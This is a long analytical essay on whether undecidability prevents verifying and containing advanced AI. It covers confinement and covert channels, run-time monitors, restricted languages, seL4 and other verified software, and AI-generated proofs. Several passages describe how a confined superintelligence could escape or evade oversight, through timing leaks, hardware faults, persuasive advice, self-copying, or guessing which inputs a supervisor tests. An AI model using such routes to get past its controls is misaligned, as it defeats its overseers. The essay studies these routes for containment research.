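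In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is to prevent the program from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Even if the program can't send messages or write files, it can leak the data by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use. Another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed and read them as ones and zeros. At one bit per second, this would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes.

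Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. It fails the first condition unless engineers have found every such channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. It also fails the second condition, because no single step is forbidden. As with the program that prints 42, the difficulty is that a slow calculation is a leak only if the program would have run faster on different data.

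Lampson proposes letting the customer determine what goes into the channel. The operating system would make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's choice, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk operations. A less demanding option is to limit how many bits can leak. Purdue University's lecture notes describe a 1975 reply in which Steven Lipner considers giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity. Lipner doubted that this would be enough, since users can also tell the time outside the system, and thought that closing covert channels would slow computers unreasonably.

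None of these remedies requires predicting whether the program would have leaked. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, but he treated confinement as a constraint that people impose on a program when it runs. He also accepted that confinement would stop some programs from working, a possibility that Alfonseca and colleagues' definition does not allow for.

**Advice that persuades someone to act.** Suppose a machine recommends a treatment, a doctor follows the advice, and the patient dies. Every word could pass through a monitor that the machine can't alter, so the first and third conditions might hold. The second condition is the problem, because the monitor's last chance to intervene comes before the doctor reads the advice, and the words may be harmful only because of what this doctor will do with them.

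Lampson's rule for software was that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined too. If the advice were code, operators could apply this rule by running the code under another monitor. They can't confine a doctor in the same way, although a hospital could require a second doctor to approve the treatment.

Operators could also restrict how the AI communicates. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's suggestion that a confined AI should answer only yes or no. Each answer then carries at most one bit, but 20 answers can still pick out one of about a million options. The restriction makes manipulation harder, but it also makes the AI's advice much less useful.

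### When the last chance to intervene comes too early

Hamlen and colleagues describe a case in which undecidability does defeat a monitor. A service lends a resource to one untrusted program at a time. It can't take the resource back or stop the program from using it, but the program can announce that it has finished. The service should accept the announcement only if the program will never use the resource again, because the service will then lend the resource to another program.

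No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will use the resource again, since a program might do so only if some calculation halts. If a monitor waited for the forbidden use, as it did with HaltHarm, two programs would have the resource by then, and the service could not stop either of them.

With HaltHarm, the last chance to intervene comes immediately before the harm. Here it comes at the announcement, which may be much earlier. Control is the extreme case, since the only chance to intervene comes before the first step. The theorem therefore matters most in practice when people must make an irrevocable decision about a program whose later behaviour could depend on arbitrary calculations. Letting a superintelligence copy itself to computers that its operators don't control might be such a decision. The operators could still refuse every request it makes to copy itself, just as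 the service could refuse to lend anything twice. This would prevent the harm without predicting it, but they would lose any benefit a harmless copy might have brought.

Undecidability can also affect which rules engineers choose. Basin and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine, for every rule written as a context-free grammar (a notation that can describe nested structures), whether a monitor could enforce it. For rules that a machine with finitely many states can check, an algorithm can determine whether a monitor could enforce them and, if so, construct it, although the computation may grow very quickly with the size of the rule. Engineers can avoid the undecidable case by writing their rules in this simpler form.

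Most of the other difficulties would remain even if engineers had a device that correctly answered every halting question. They could use it to analyze a model of a computer, but not to find a physical route to the disk that the model left out. It wouldn't stop a clock either, and engineers would still have to decide which acts to count as harmful. It would solve the lending problem, because the service could use it to check whether a search for a later use of the resource would ever succeed. In the doctor's case, it would help only if someone already had an accurate model of how the doctor would respond and a definition of harm to apply to the result.

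## Whether a system restricted enough to verify can still be general

Engineers can also deal with undecidability by designing a machine that never runs arbitrary programs. CSER proposes this for advanced AI. It argues that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, so even a machine that surpassed people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to execute arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this kind of proposal. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and give train scheduling as an example. But they think a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They don't explain why those problems require unrestricted programs. Programmers already use several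 restricted languages, which give some idea of what programmers give up by accepting a restriction.

### Languages in which every program stops

Suppose a programming language requires the number of repetitions in a loop to be fixed before the loop starts. Every program in this language stops. A programmer can still use it to multiply numbers, sort lists or look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture among the first billion even numbers, but can't write a search that continues until it finds one. Nobody could write HaltHarm in it, because HaltHarm has to run T for as long as T takes. The proof languages Coq and Lean are more flexible. In proofs, they let a function call itself, but only if each call works on something smaller, by a measure the language can check.

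Any language in which every program stops leaves out some programs that always stop. The programs in the language that take a number and return a number can be put in a numbered list. Let D be a program that takes n, runs program n on the input n, and adds 1 to the result. D always stops, because every program on the list does. But D can't be on the list, because it gives a different answer from program n when the input is n. The language also can't express a program that takes any n and runs program n, because a programmer could easily turn that program into D.

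This loss seems small for the tasks that Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind. A program that simulates ten years of an epidemic in one-day steps repeats its calculation about 3,650 times, and a climate model also runs for a fixed number of steps. A programmer who doesn't know how many steps a task needs can set a limit of 10^30, which no existing computer could reach, so the language excludes almost nothing that anyone could run to completion.

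But a guarantee that a program eventually stops is also of little use by itself. A program with a limit of 10^30 steps could take longer than a human lifetime to finish. The guarantee also doesn't make harm decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and harm people if T has stopped by then. This program always finishes, so simulating it reveals what it does for a given n. But it is harmless for every n exactly when T never halts on I, and no algorithm can decide that for every T and I. To make harm decidable, engineers also have to limit the inputs.

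### The Linux verifier

Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, applies a much tighter restriction. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs, such as network traffic filters, into the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the computer. A faulty program there could crash the computer or expose its data, so Linux checks each one with a verifier before accepting it.

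The verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could have, much as Astrée does with intervals. It rejects the program if any path might use memory outside the permitted areas or run for too long. It originally rejected every program with a loop, but since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end, as long as it examines no more than a million instructions in total. Programs can call only the kernel functions on an approved list.

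Developers have to satisfy the verifier as well as write a correct program. It rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to split up or supplement with checks it can analyze. The guarantee is also narrow. The verifier may accept a program that discards all of a hospital's network traffic, since that breaks no rule about memory or running time. The verifier itself can also be wrong. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the range of some 32-bit values, which allowed an accepted program to read and write kernel memory it should not have been able to access.

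An eBPF program finishes quickly, but the kernel runs it again whenever a relevant event occurs, such as the arrival of a data packet, and the program can save data between runs. A series of short runs can therefore carry out a much longer calculation. The verifier's guarantee about memory holds for the whole series because it covers every value the saved data could have. Its guarantee about running time covers only individual runs.

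### Building an AI from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply restriction by construction to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and in a longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), published in the refereed journal Scientific Reports. They assume there is a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI whether all its outputs would pass the judge. But engineers could start with a finite set of components that provably pass, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve this property. Every system built this way would be aligned according to the judge, and engineers could build any number of them.

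Melo and colleagues' main example concerns halting. An ordinary neural network always halts because it passes numbers through a fixed, finite series of layers, each of which performs a fixed number of simple operations. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs and submit each output to the judge. This makes alignment decidable, although they acknowledge that the search would be intractable. A language model that reads 100,000 words or word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^469,897 possible inputs.

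Melo and colleagues write that other properties of an autonomous system, including its alignment, are decidable if the system is guaranteed to halt. This is true when the inputs have a fixed size, as in their example, but not in general. The program that runs T for n steps is a counterexample.

If two programs halt on every input, so does a program that runs one and passes the result to the other. Harmlessness, however, is often lost when programs are combined. Suppose a patient can safely take 10 milligrams of a drug a day, and two programs that control the pump each provably deliver no more than that. A larger program that runs both may deliver 20. Engineers could prevent this by proving something stronger about each program, for example that it never raises the patient's total for the day above 10 milligrams, but they would have to anticipate the interaction when they wrote the specification.

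Melo and colleagues would exclude the combined pump program, because they allow only operations that preserve the property. However, they don't identify any way to combine useful AI components while preserving alignment. Halting is the only property they examine under composition, and they leave the composition of aligned functions in language models to future work.

In the most practical method Melo and colleagues give for guaranteeing alignment, a judge examines each output as the system runs, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute. The method doesn't depend on composition, so it works for any model that always halts, however its engineers built it. It has the difficulties of any run-time monitor, including the need for a substitute that really is harmless. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main difficulty.

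### What present systems can run

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token in a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the layers of the network once. The text has a maximum length, so a forward pass always finishes. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) accepts that deployed language models with a fixed maximum length and finite numerical precision are not strictly Turing-complete, and that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them.

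The process that surrounds the forward pass may not finish. A model usually stops writing when it generates a special end token, which it might never do, so developers cut it off after a set number of tokens. An agent adds another loop, in which the model reads the results of its last action, selects the next one and continues until it determines that the task is finished. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop might never end even if every forward pass does, and that a judge for single outputs doesn't cover the loop as a whole. They also discuss a technique that prolongs a reasoning model's output by replacing the token that would end its reasoning with the word "Wait".

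An agent that can store files and run code can simulate any Turing machine, given enough storage and time, so it has the ability that Alfonseca and colleagues' Assumption 2 requires. But their theorem also depends on a link between the programs the agent runs and the harm it does. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a program T on an input I and delete a hospital's records if T ever stops. An agent that obeyed every instruction of this form would be a real version of HaltHarm, and no algorithm could decide for every T and I whether it would delete the records. An agent that refused to delete the records, or had no access to them, could run the same programs without creating this problem.

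A developer can therefore give an agent the ability to run any program but restrict how it uses that ability. The simplest restriction is a time limit. An agent allowed to run any program for up to a month loses very little, because people rarely want to wait longer than that for a result. The limit makes harm decidable in principle, as in bounded checking, but the checker may still have to examine everything that could happen in a month.

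Melo and colleagues recognise that a limit has to be much tighter to be useful. They suggest a time limit of about 2^80 steps, rather than 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. A computer running a billion steps a second would still need 38 million years to reach 2^80. The Linux verifier, which does check programs successfully, stops after a million instructions. Restrictions that only make a question decidable can leave a system almost as general as before, but those that make checking feasible tend to reduce its generality much more.

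Melo and colleagues also propose giving the AI a reason to stop. Its utility would be R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. For example, if the reward can never exceed 100 and the penalty after t steps is e^(0.1t), then utility is negative from step 47 onwards. But this guarantees a halt only if the AI pursues its given utility function, and whether an AI implements its intended objective is the question they set out to answer. Their other method, a counter outside the model that cuts off its power, is safer because it doesn't depend on what the model pursues.

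### Claims that a general system must be universal

Several papers published since 2025 argue that restriction can't rescue verification, because a system that is restricted enough to verify is no longer general. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. Their article appeared in a refereed journal, PNAS Nexus, with the formal proof, a reduction to the halting problem, in a supplement. A preprint from the previous year, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), gives the reasoning informally:

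1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, must be computationally universal.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a universal system from outside.
3. Anything that enforces limits on the system is itself a formal system, so by Gödel's theorem there are truths it can't prove.
4. No finite series of controls can therefore guarantee alignment.

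CSER's proposal denies the first premise, for which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give little argument. They note that a system limited to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, would be predictable but too weak for general intelligence. This is plausible, but many systems are stronger than Presburger arithmetic without being universal. A language with only fixed-length loops can multiply, run a climate model and do nearly everything else that people use computers for. The 2026 article calls universality only "presumably" necessary for AGI, so its conclusion depends on the point in dispute.

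The third premise doesn't support the conclusion either, because a control can work without being able to prove every truth about the system it controls. For example, a monitor can block HaltHarm's harmful operation without proving anything about T.

In a preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that people should accept misalignment and rely on competition among diverse AI agents. They tested how agents influence each other in ten debates on ethical questions, totalling 1,029 comments, and found that open models changed their stated opinions more often than proprietary ones. This finding is irrelevant to whether a general system must be universal. They also argue that the probability that all the agents are harmful at once falls exponentially as more are added. That holds only if the agents fail independently, yet the researchers suggest that shared biases in training data may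 explain why the models gave similar answers. And one harmful agent may be enough. If each of five independent agents has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is harmful is 41 per cent.

### A limit on certificates

Agarwal's unrefereed preprint claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable all at once if its certificates have to cover every possible input. This claim doesn't require the AI to be universal. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

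Part of the argument rests on the known difficulty of verifying neural networks, even those that always halt. The other part is meant to hold however easy verification is to compute. A tractable procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, so two systems might agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. If one is aligned and the other isn't, a sound procedure has to reject both, which makes it incomplete because it rejects an aligned system.

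This second part is correct for procedures that only test a system's behaviour, but developers can also read the system's code or parameters. In Agarwal's own example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than some threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at a finite number of points might not distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but anyone who can read the threshold can compare it with 0.05.

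Agarwal's experiment also uses a method that inspects the system itself. Agarwal trained a small neural network to give an output of at least 0.5 for every point in a certain square, then used interval analysis to check whether it did. The analysis verified this for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square. Each region contains infinitely many points, which no finite number of tests could cover. The analysis was inconclusive for regions of 64 per cent or more. The network was right at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the square, in which case the whole square should not have been certified.

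Agarwal accepts that developers can have any two of the three properties, and recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which one they give up. CSER's proposal is compatible with this. Engineers who restrict a system so that they can verify it only need a procedure that recognises that system as aligned, not one that recognises every aligned system.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's unrefereed June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses the restriction reply. He accepts Melo and colleagues' point that checking one finite machine is decidable. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, implies that no algorithm can decide which statements hold in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, a guarantee he thinks an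 AGI needs because it might change itself into any of them.

If the operators fix the amount of memory, every later version of the system has to fit in it, so checking every state the computer could reach would already cover them all. This check would not cover a system that acquires more computers, but operators could treat acquiring them as a forbidden act.

His other, stronger reply to Melo and colleagues is that checking some properties of even a single finite machine can take impractically long. He compares this with chess, which has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to work out the best move in each. But the difficulty depends on the property. A programmer can easily prove that a chess program always makes a legal move, however well it plays, because the proof doesn't have to explain why its moves are good. Whether a general AI could have a similarly simple rule that kept people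 safe depends on how harm is specified.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether self-modification will preserve the program's status as safe or unsafe. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The proof assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces any output is unsafe and remains so after the change.

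He infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, which on his definition is no longer general. This doesn't follow. Suppose each program either prints one number or runs forever without printing. Programs that print 13 or print nothing count as unsafe, and all others are safe. Each self-modification adds 1 to the number printed. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, since a program that prints 12 is safe and its next version is not. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will change, because it would have to work out what arbitrarily complicated programs print. But a program that simply prints 14 will go on to print 15, 16 and so on, so it changes at every step and provably never prints 13.

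Gumbau Mezquita himself describes a way around the theorem. If developers allow only a small, fixed set of self-modifications, it may be that none of them ever turns a safe program into an unsafe one, in which case the theorem "simply does not apply". He says the system would lose some capacity to improve itself but doesn't estimate how much.

Developers could also let the system adopt a new version of itself only when it comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. Without one, the old version would keep running. An unsafe version would then never replace a safe one, provided the checker and the specification were right and the system couldn't alter either. The system would have to forgo improvements it couldn't prove safe, which for a large neural network might be nearly all of them. Gumbau Mezquita warns that a new version might act before anyone had finished checking it, but this happens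 only if operators start it too early.

### Supervisors for supervisors

If people can't verify an AI themselves, they might use a second AI to supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress:

1. A supervisor that can verify everything a Turing-complete AI might do must itself be Turing-complete.
2. The supervisor also modifies itself, in ways that could make it unsafe.
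3. By his theorem on self-modification, no algorithm can certify that it will remain a correct supervisor.
4. A third AI that supervised the second would have the same problem, and so would every AI after it.

The second premise is an extra assumption, because a supervisor can be Turing-complete without modifying itself. A universal machine can run any program while its own rules stay fixed. The first premise is also stronger than supervision requires. A supervisor doesn't have to work out everything the AI might do if it only has to block forbidden actions or check a proof the AI supplies.

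Gumbau Mezquita replies that a supervisor weaker than the AI will always have a blind spot. He proves that if a supervisor bases its verdict only on the AI's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some unsafe AI will pass every check. This is a serious problem for testing, especially if the AI can work out which inputs the supervisor will use. But his result doesn't cover a supervisor that reads the AI's code, or a proof about it, and reasons about all inputs at once.

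A program that checks proofs can be much simpler than the systems the proofs describe, because it doesn't have to find the proofs or predict what the systems will do. It can also stay the same while the AI changes. A chain of supervisors could therefore end with a fixed proof checker that people had examined themselves, if anyone could produce a proof about the AI for it to check.

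## What formally verified software guarantees and costs

CSER cites formal verification as evidence that people can guarantee how a particular program will behave, and mentions a proof that engineers had implemented an operating system correctly. It doesn't name the system, but the best-known example is seL4, which researchers at the Australian institute NICTA verified in 2009. As a kernel, seL4 has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it could undermine every program on the computer. It is a microkernel, which does as little as possible itself and leaves jobs such as operating a printer to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions of a particular processor.

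### From specification to compiled program

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail, all in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Coq.

| Description | Contents | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each request to the kernel does | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms that do it | 13,000 |
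| Translated C code | The program itself | 15,000 |

The researchers proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning it never does anything the one above doesn't allow. Suppose a specification keeps waiting messages in a set and allows any one of them to be removed and delivered next. The code stores the messages in numbered slots and always delivers the oldest. To prove refinement, someone first defines the slots and the set as matching when they contain the same messages. They then prove that if the two match, every step the code takes corresponds to a step the specification allows, and the two still match afterwards. If they match at the start, they will therefore match after any number of steps, so nobody has to follow the program to its end, as with the closed sets in the busy beaver proof.

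The proof connecting the abstract and executable specifications takes 110,000 lines, and the proof connecting the executable specification to the C code takes 55,000. With supporting libraries, the total is 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates at about 3,500 printed pages. Much of this establishes invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that if an object refers to another, the kernel can also trace the reference back from the second object to the first. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other.

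The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code, but a processor runs the binary, the machine instructions a compiler produces from that code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that an automatic tool later proved that seL4's binary behaves as the C code requires. Users therefore no longer have to trust the compiler, because the tool should fail to find a proof if the compiler mistranslated the kernel.

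### What the proof covers

If the assumptions behind its proof are true, seL4 never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and it completes every request a program makes. No program can take it over by sending a malformed request. Later proofs showed that programs can't change data without permission, and that they can't read it without permission except through some leaks that the proof doesn't cover.

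Verification also improved the code. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and verification then revealed another 144. Most of those 144 were simple mistakes such as typos, but Klein and colleagues write that many could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

The results hold for any program running on the kernel, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious", because Klein and colleagues assume only that a program might make arbitrary changes to any memory it can access. A computer with seL4 can run HaltHarm or any other program that fits in its memory. As with the monitor that guards the boot sector, nobody has to predict whether a program will try to change a file without permission, because the proof shows that the attempt would fail.

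The seL4 proof supports CSER's position in a way CSER doesn't mention. CSER proposes an AI that never executes arbitrary subroutines, but seL4 runs arbitrary programs and still has a useful guarantee that covers all of them. The ability to run any program, which Alfonseca and colleagues require in Assumption 2, therefore doesn't prevent people from proving things about a machine. The proof also helps meet one condition for a real run-time monitor, because it shows that the programs seL4 supervises can't alter the kernel.

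The proof of seL4 doesn't show that the programs running on it are harmless. If an operator gives a program permission to control a drug pump, seL4 will correctly pass on the program's instruction to deliver a fatal dose.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything a guarantee takes for granted. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, lists what seL4's guarantee assumes, including the following:

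- The assembly code is correct.
- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as its makers describe, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. (A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data.)
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- Isabelle checks the proof correctly, and the logic it uses is consistent.

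Trustworthy Systems thinks the last assumption is much less likely to cause problems than the others, partly because a small, separate program can recheck Isabelle's proofs. The group also accepts that no proof can remove every assumption about the physical world, such as the assumption that a cosmic ray won't change the computer's memory.

The specification is also part of the trusted computing base. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that mistakes in the specification are easier to find because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation.

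Researchers can still miss flaws in a specification. While later working to prove that seL4 stops programs from reading data without permission, the researchers discovered many ways for information to pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. The code had matched its specification all along, but the specification allowed the leaks. According to Klein and colleagues, the researchers changed how the kernel divides time between programs, and they now require users who want strict separation to configure the system to block the other leaks.

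### Random tests of a verified compiler

Testing verified software as if it were unverified is one way to find out how useful the proof is. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports such tests on 11 compilers, including CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct.

Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a number summarising the results of their calculations. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran all the versions. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, but the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with undefined results and another 52 for which a compiler may choose among several. Csmith therefore has to analyse each program while writing it to ensure that the result doesn't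 depend on any of these.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. They found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

CompCert's bugs were in the parts that its proof didn't cover or modelled incompletely. Six mistranslations came from its unverified front end, which first processes a program's text. For example, one program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false because CompCert treated both as numbers that can't be negative.

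Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. The model left out this limit, so the proof was correct for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into machine code, caught the mistake.

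Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, which rearranges a program to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that section. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could find no mistranslations in its development version.

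Random tests can't prove that no bugs remain, but these results are strong evidence that the proof removed a kind of fault that the developers of the other compilers had not. John Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that anyone who wants confidence in CompCert still needs to check its formal descriptions of C and of the x86 processor, or keep testing it against other compilers.

### Bugs around verified distributed systems

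A distributed system runs on several computers, often so that a service can continue when one of them fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages and agreeing on results, and protocols are hard to implement correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it under difficult conditions, such as duplicated messages and disk errors.

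| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the program searching for a proof had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
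| Protocols | 0 | None |

The second example is the most worrying because the tool would approve any program, even one containing a plainly false claim. The crash could also happen in practice, since IronFleet's developers had packaged the proof-searching program with incompatible libraries that kept it from running.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the third example by changing seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests. The altered version still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but didn't consider it a bug, because they had never understood the specification to rule out duplicates. A proof can't settle a disagreement about what the specification should require.

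One of the 11 shim-layer bugs crashed code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover the program's memory use, much as Bentley had ignored the maximum size of an integer.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have far more users. The lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, because engineers have struggled with these protocols for decades.

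Verified code rarely fails because the proof should expose a mistake in it. For the code to fail, the developers must also make a mistake in the specification or tools that hides the first one. The shim layer lacks this protection, so a single mistake there can crash a server.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Some assumptions are harder to test because they concern the processor itself. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that exploit the way modern processors save time. A processor often runs the next few instructions before a check has finished, then discards their results if the check fails.

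In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a secret byte from the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but before it does, it may run the next instructions using the byte. Those instructions load one of 256 locations in the program's own memory, chosen by the byte's value. The processor then discards the results, but the loaded location remains in the cache. The program times a read of each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

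Spectre makes another program leak its own data. Suppose that program always checks that a position is inside an array before reading it. An attacker can train the processor to predict that the check will succeed. When the attacker then supplies a position outside the array, the processor reads it before the check fails, and the cache again reveals what it read.

A proof that the program never reads outside its array would still be valid after the attack. The proof would assume that the processor runs instructions one at a time and that a read it cancels leaves no trace. Those assumptions were wrong about real processors, but a proof checker couldn't have detected this, since it only checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

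Trustworthy Systems excludes timing leaks from seL4's confidentiality proof and acknowledges that its hardware model doesn't capture all the ways information can escape. The proof that programs can't change data without permission doesn't require the model to capture them all.

If operators ran a superintelligence on seL4, the proof would rule out many methods of escape, including some of the most common ways to take over computers. Theorem 1 doesn't weaken this substantial protection. But the superintelligence could still look for leaks through timing, hardware errors, devices that write directly to memory, or permissions that its operators shouldn't have given it. People and random tests have already found faults in the assumptions that proofs rely on, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. This is a good reason to doubt that a proof could make containment certain.

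### Why proofs remained rare

Developing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. By 2014 the researchers had spent about four more person-years on the security proofs and two on verifying the compiled program.

Klein and colleagues estimate that another such kernel would take eight person-years including the proof, less than the first because of experience and existing tools, but still twice what a standard cost model predicts for the kernel without a proof. They put the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. A high level of security certification gives a weaker guarantee and costs about $1,000 per line, by an industry rule of thumb. At $362 per line, a million lines would cost $362 million, and the true figure could be much higher because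 a large program has more parts that can affect one another.

Developers also have to repeat some of the work whenever they change the program, and the amount depends on how many invariants the change affects. Klein and colleagues give three examples:

- They designed and implemented a simple new kind of request in a day, and updated the proof in less than a week of work.
- When they added larger features, including new ways of managing memory, the proof took another one and a half to two person-years.
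- A change to how programs reply to one another affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke many existing invariants.

A company that updates its browser every few weeks could hardly work this way.

Many programs also have no precise specification. Yang and colleagues point out that developers of ordinary compilers often never wrote down exactly when it is safe to rearrange code. Even a program with a good specification may be too hard to verify unless engineers design it to be verified. The 2009 version of seL4 ran on only one processor, and its designers limited the points at which one task could interrupt another, because interruptions make proofs much harder. None of the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined ran several threads of calculation at once on one computer, although commercial ones often do.

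### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now write some of these proofs. People don't have to trust the model, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs about systems written in the programming language Rust. On 460 tasks whose original proofs relied on helper lemmas (smaller results that the main proof uses), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for its smaller Sonnet 4.5. On the benchmark overall, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the older o4-mini 17 per cent. Software that guided the models through the work raised these rates to 56 and 41 per cent.

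*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that AutoReal-Prover, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, or about 52 per cent, with up to 256 attempts at each. An earlier project had a best average of 27 per cent, but on a different selection of seL4 theorems, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model suggests each proof step and a program with fixed rules repairs any errors in that step.

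The models in *VeruSAGE-Bench* date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger, so its figures probably understate what AI can now do. *PROMISE* (2026) counts about 66,900 theorem-like statements in the seL4 project. If AutoReal-Prover's 52 per cent success rate held across all of them, people would still have to prove about 32,000, probably including most of the difficult ones, so the project's cost would probably fall by less than 52 per cent.

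The models also had an advantage they wouldn't have in a new project, because people had already worked out which statements to prove and the statements were true. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, about 80 per cent of the effort went into establishing invariants, which includes finding the right ones. If the code contains a bug, the statement that it works correctly is false, so no prover can prove it. A failed attempt is then equivalent to an "unknown" verdict, since developers can't tell whether the code is wrong or the model missed a proof.

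AI might help more with maintenance, because most of the statements to be proved already exist when engineers change a program. If AI could update proofs in hours instead of months, verification would become practical for much more software. The success rates above don't measure how well AI can update proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce also leaves the trusted computing base unchanged. It doesn't correct errors in a model of the processor or add a requirement that the specification left out. If developers let an AI write the specification as well, it might write one that is easy to satisfy. People already do this by accident. One of the specification bugs in Chapar was a test that could never fail, because it checked a condition that the previous line had already established.

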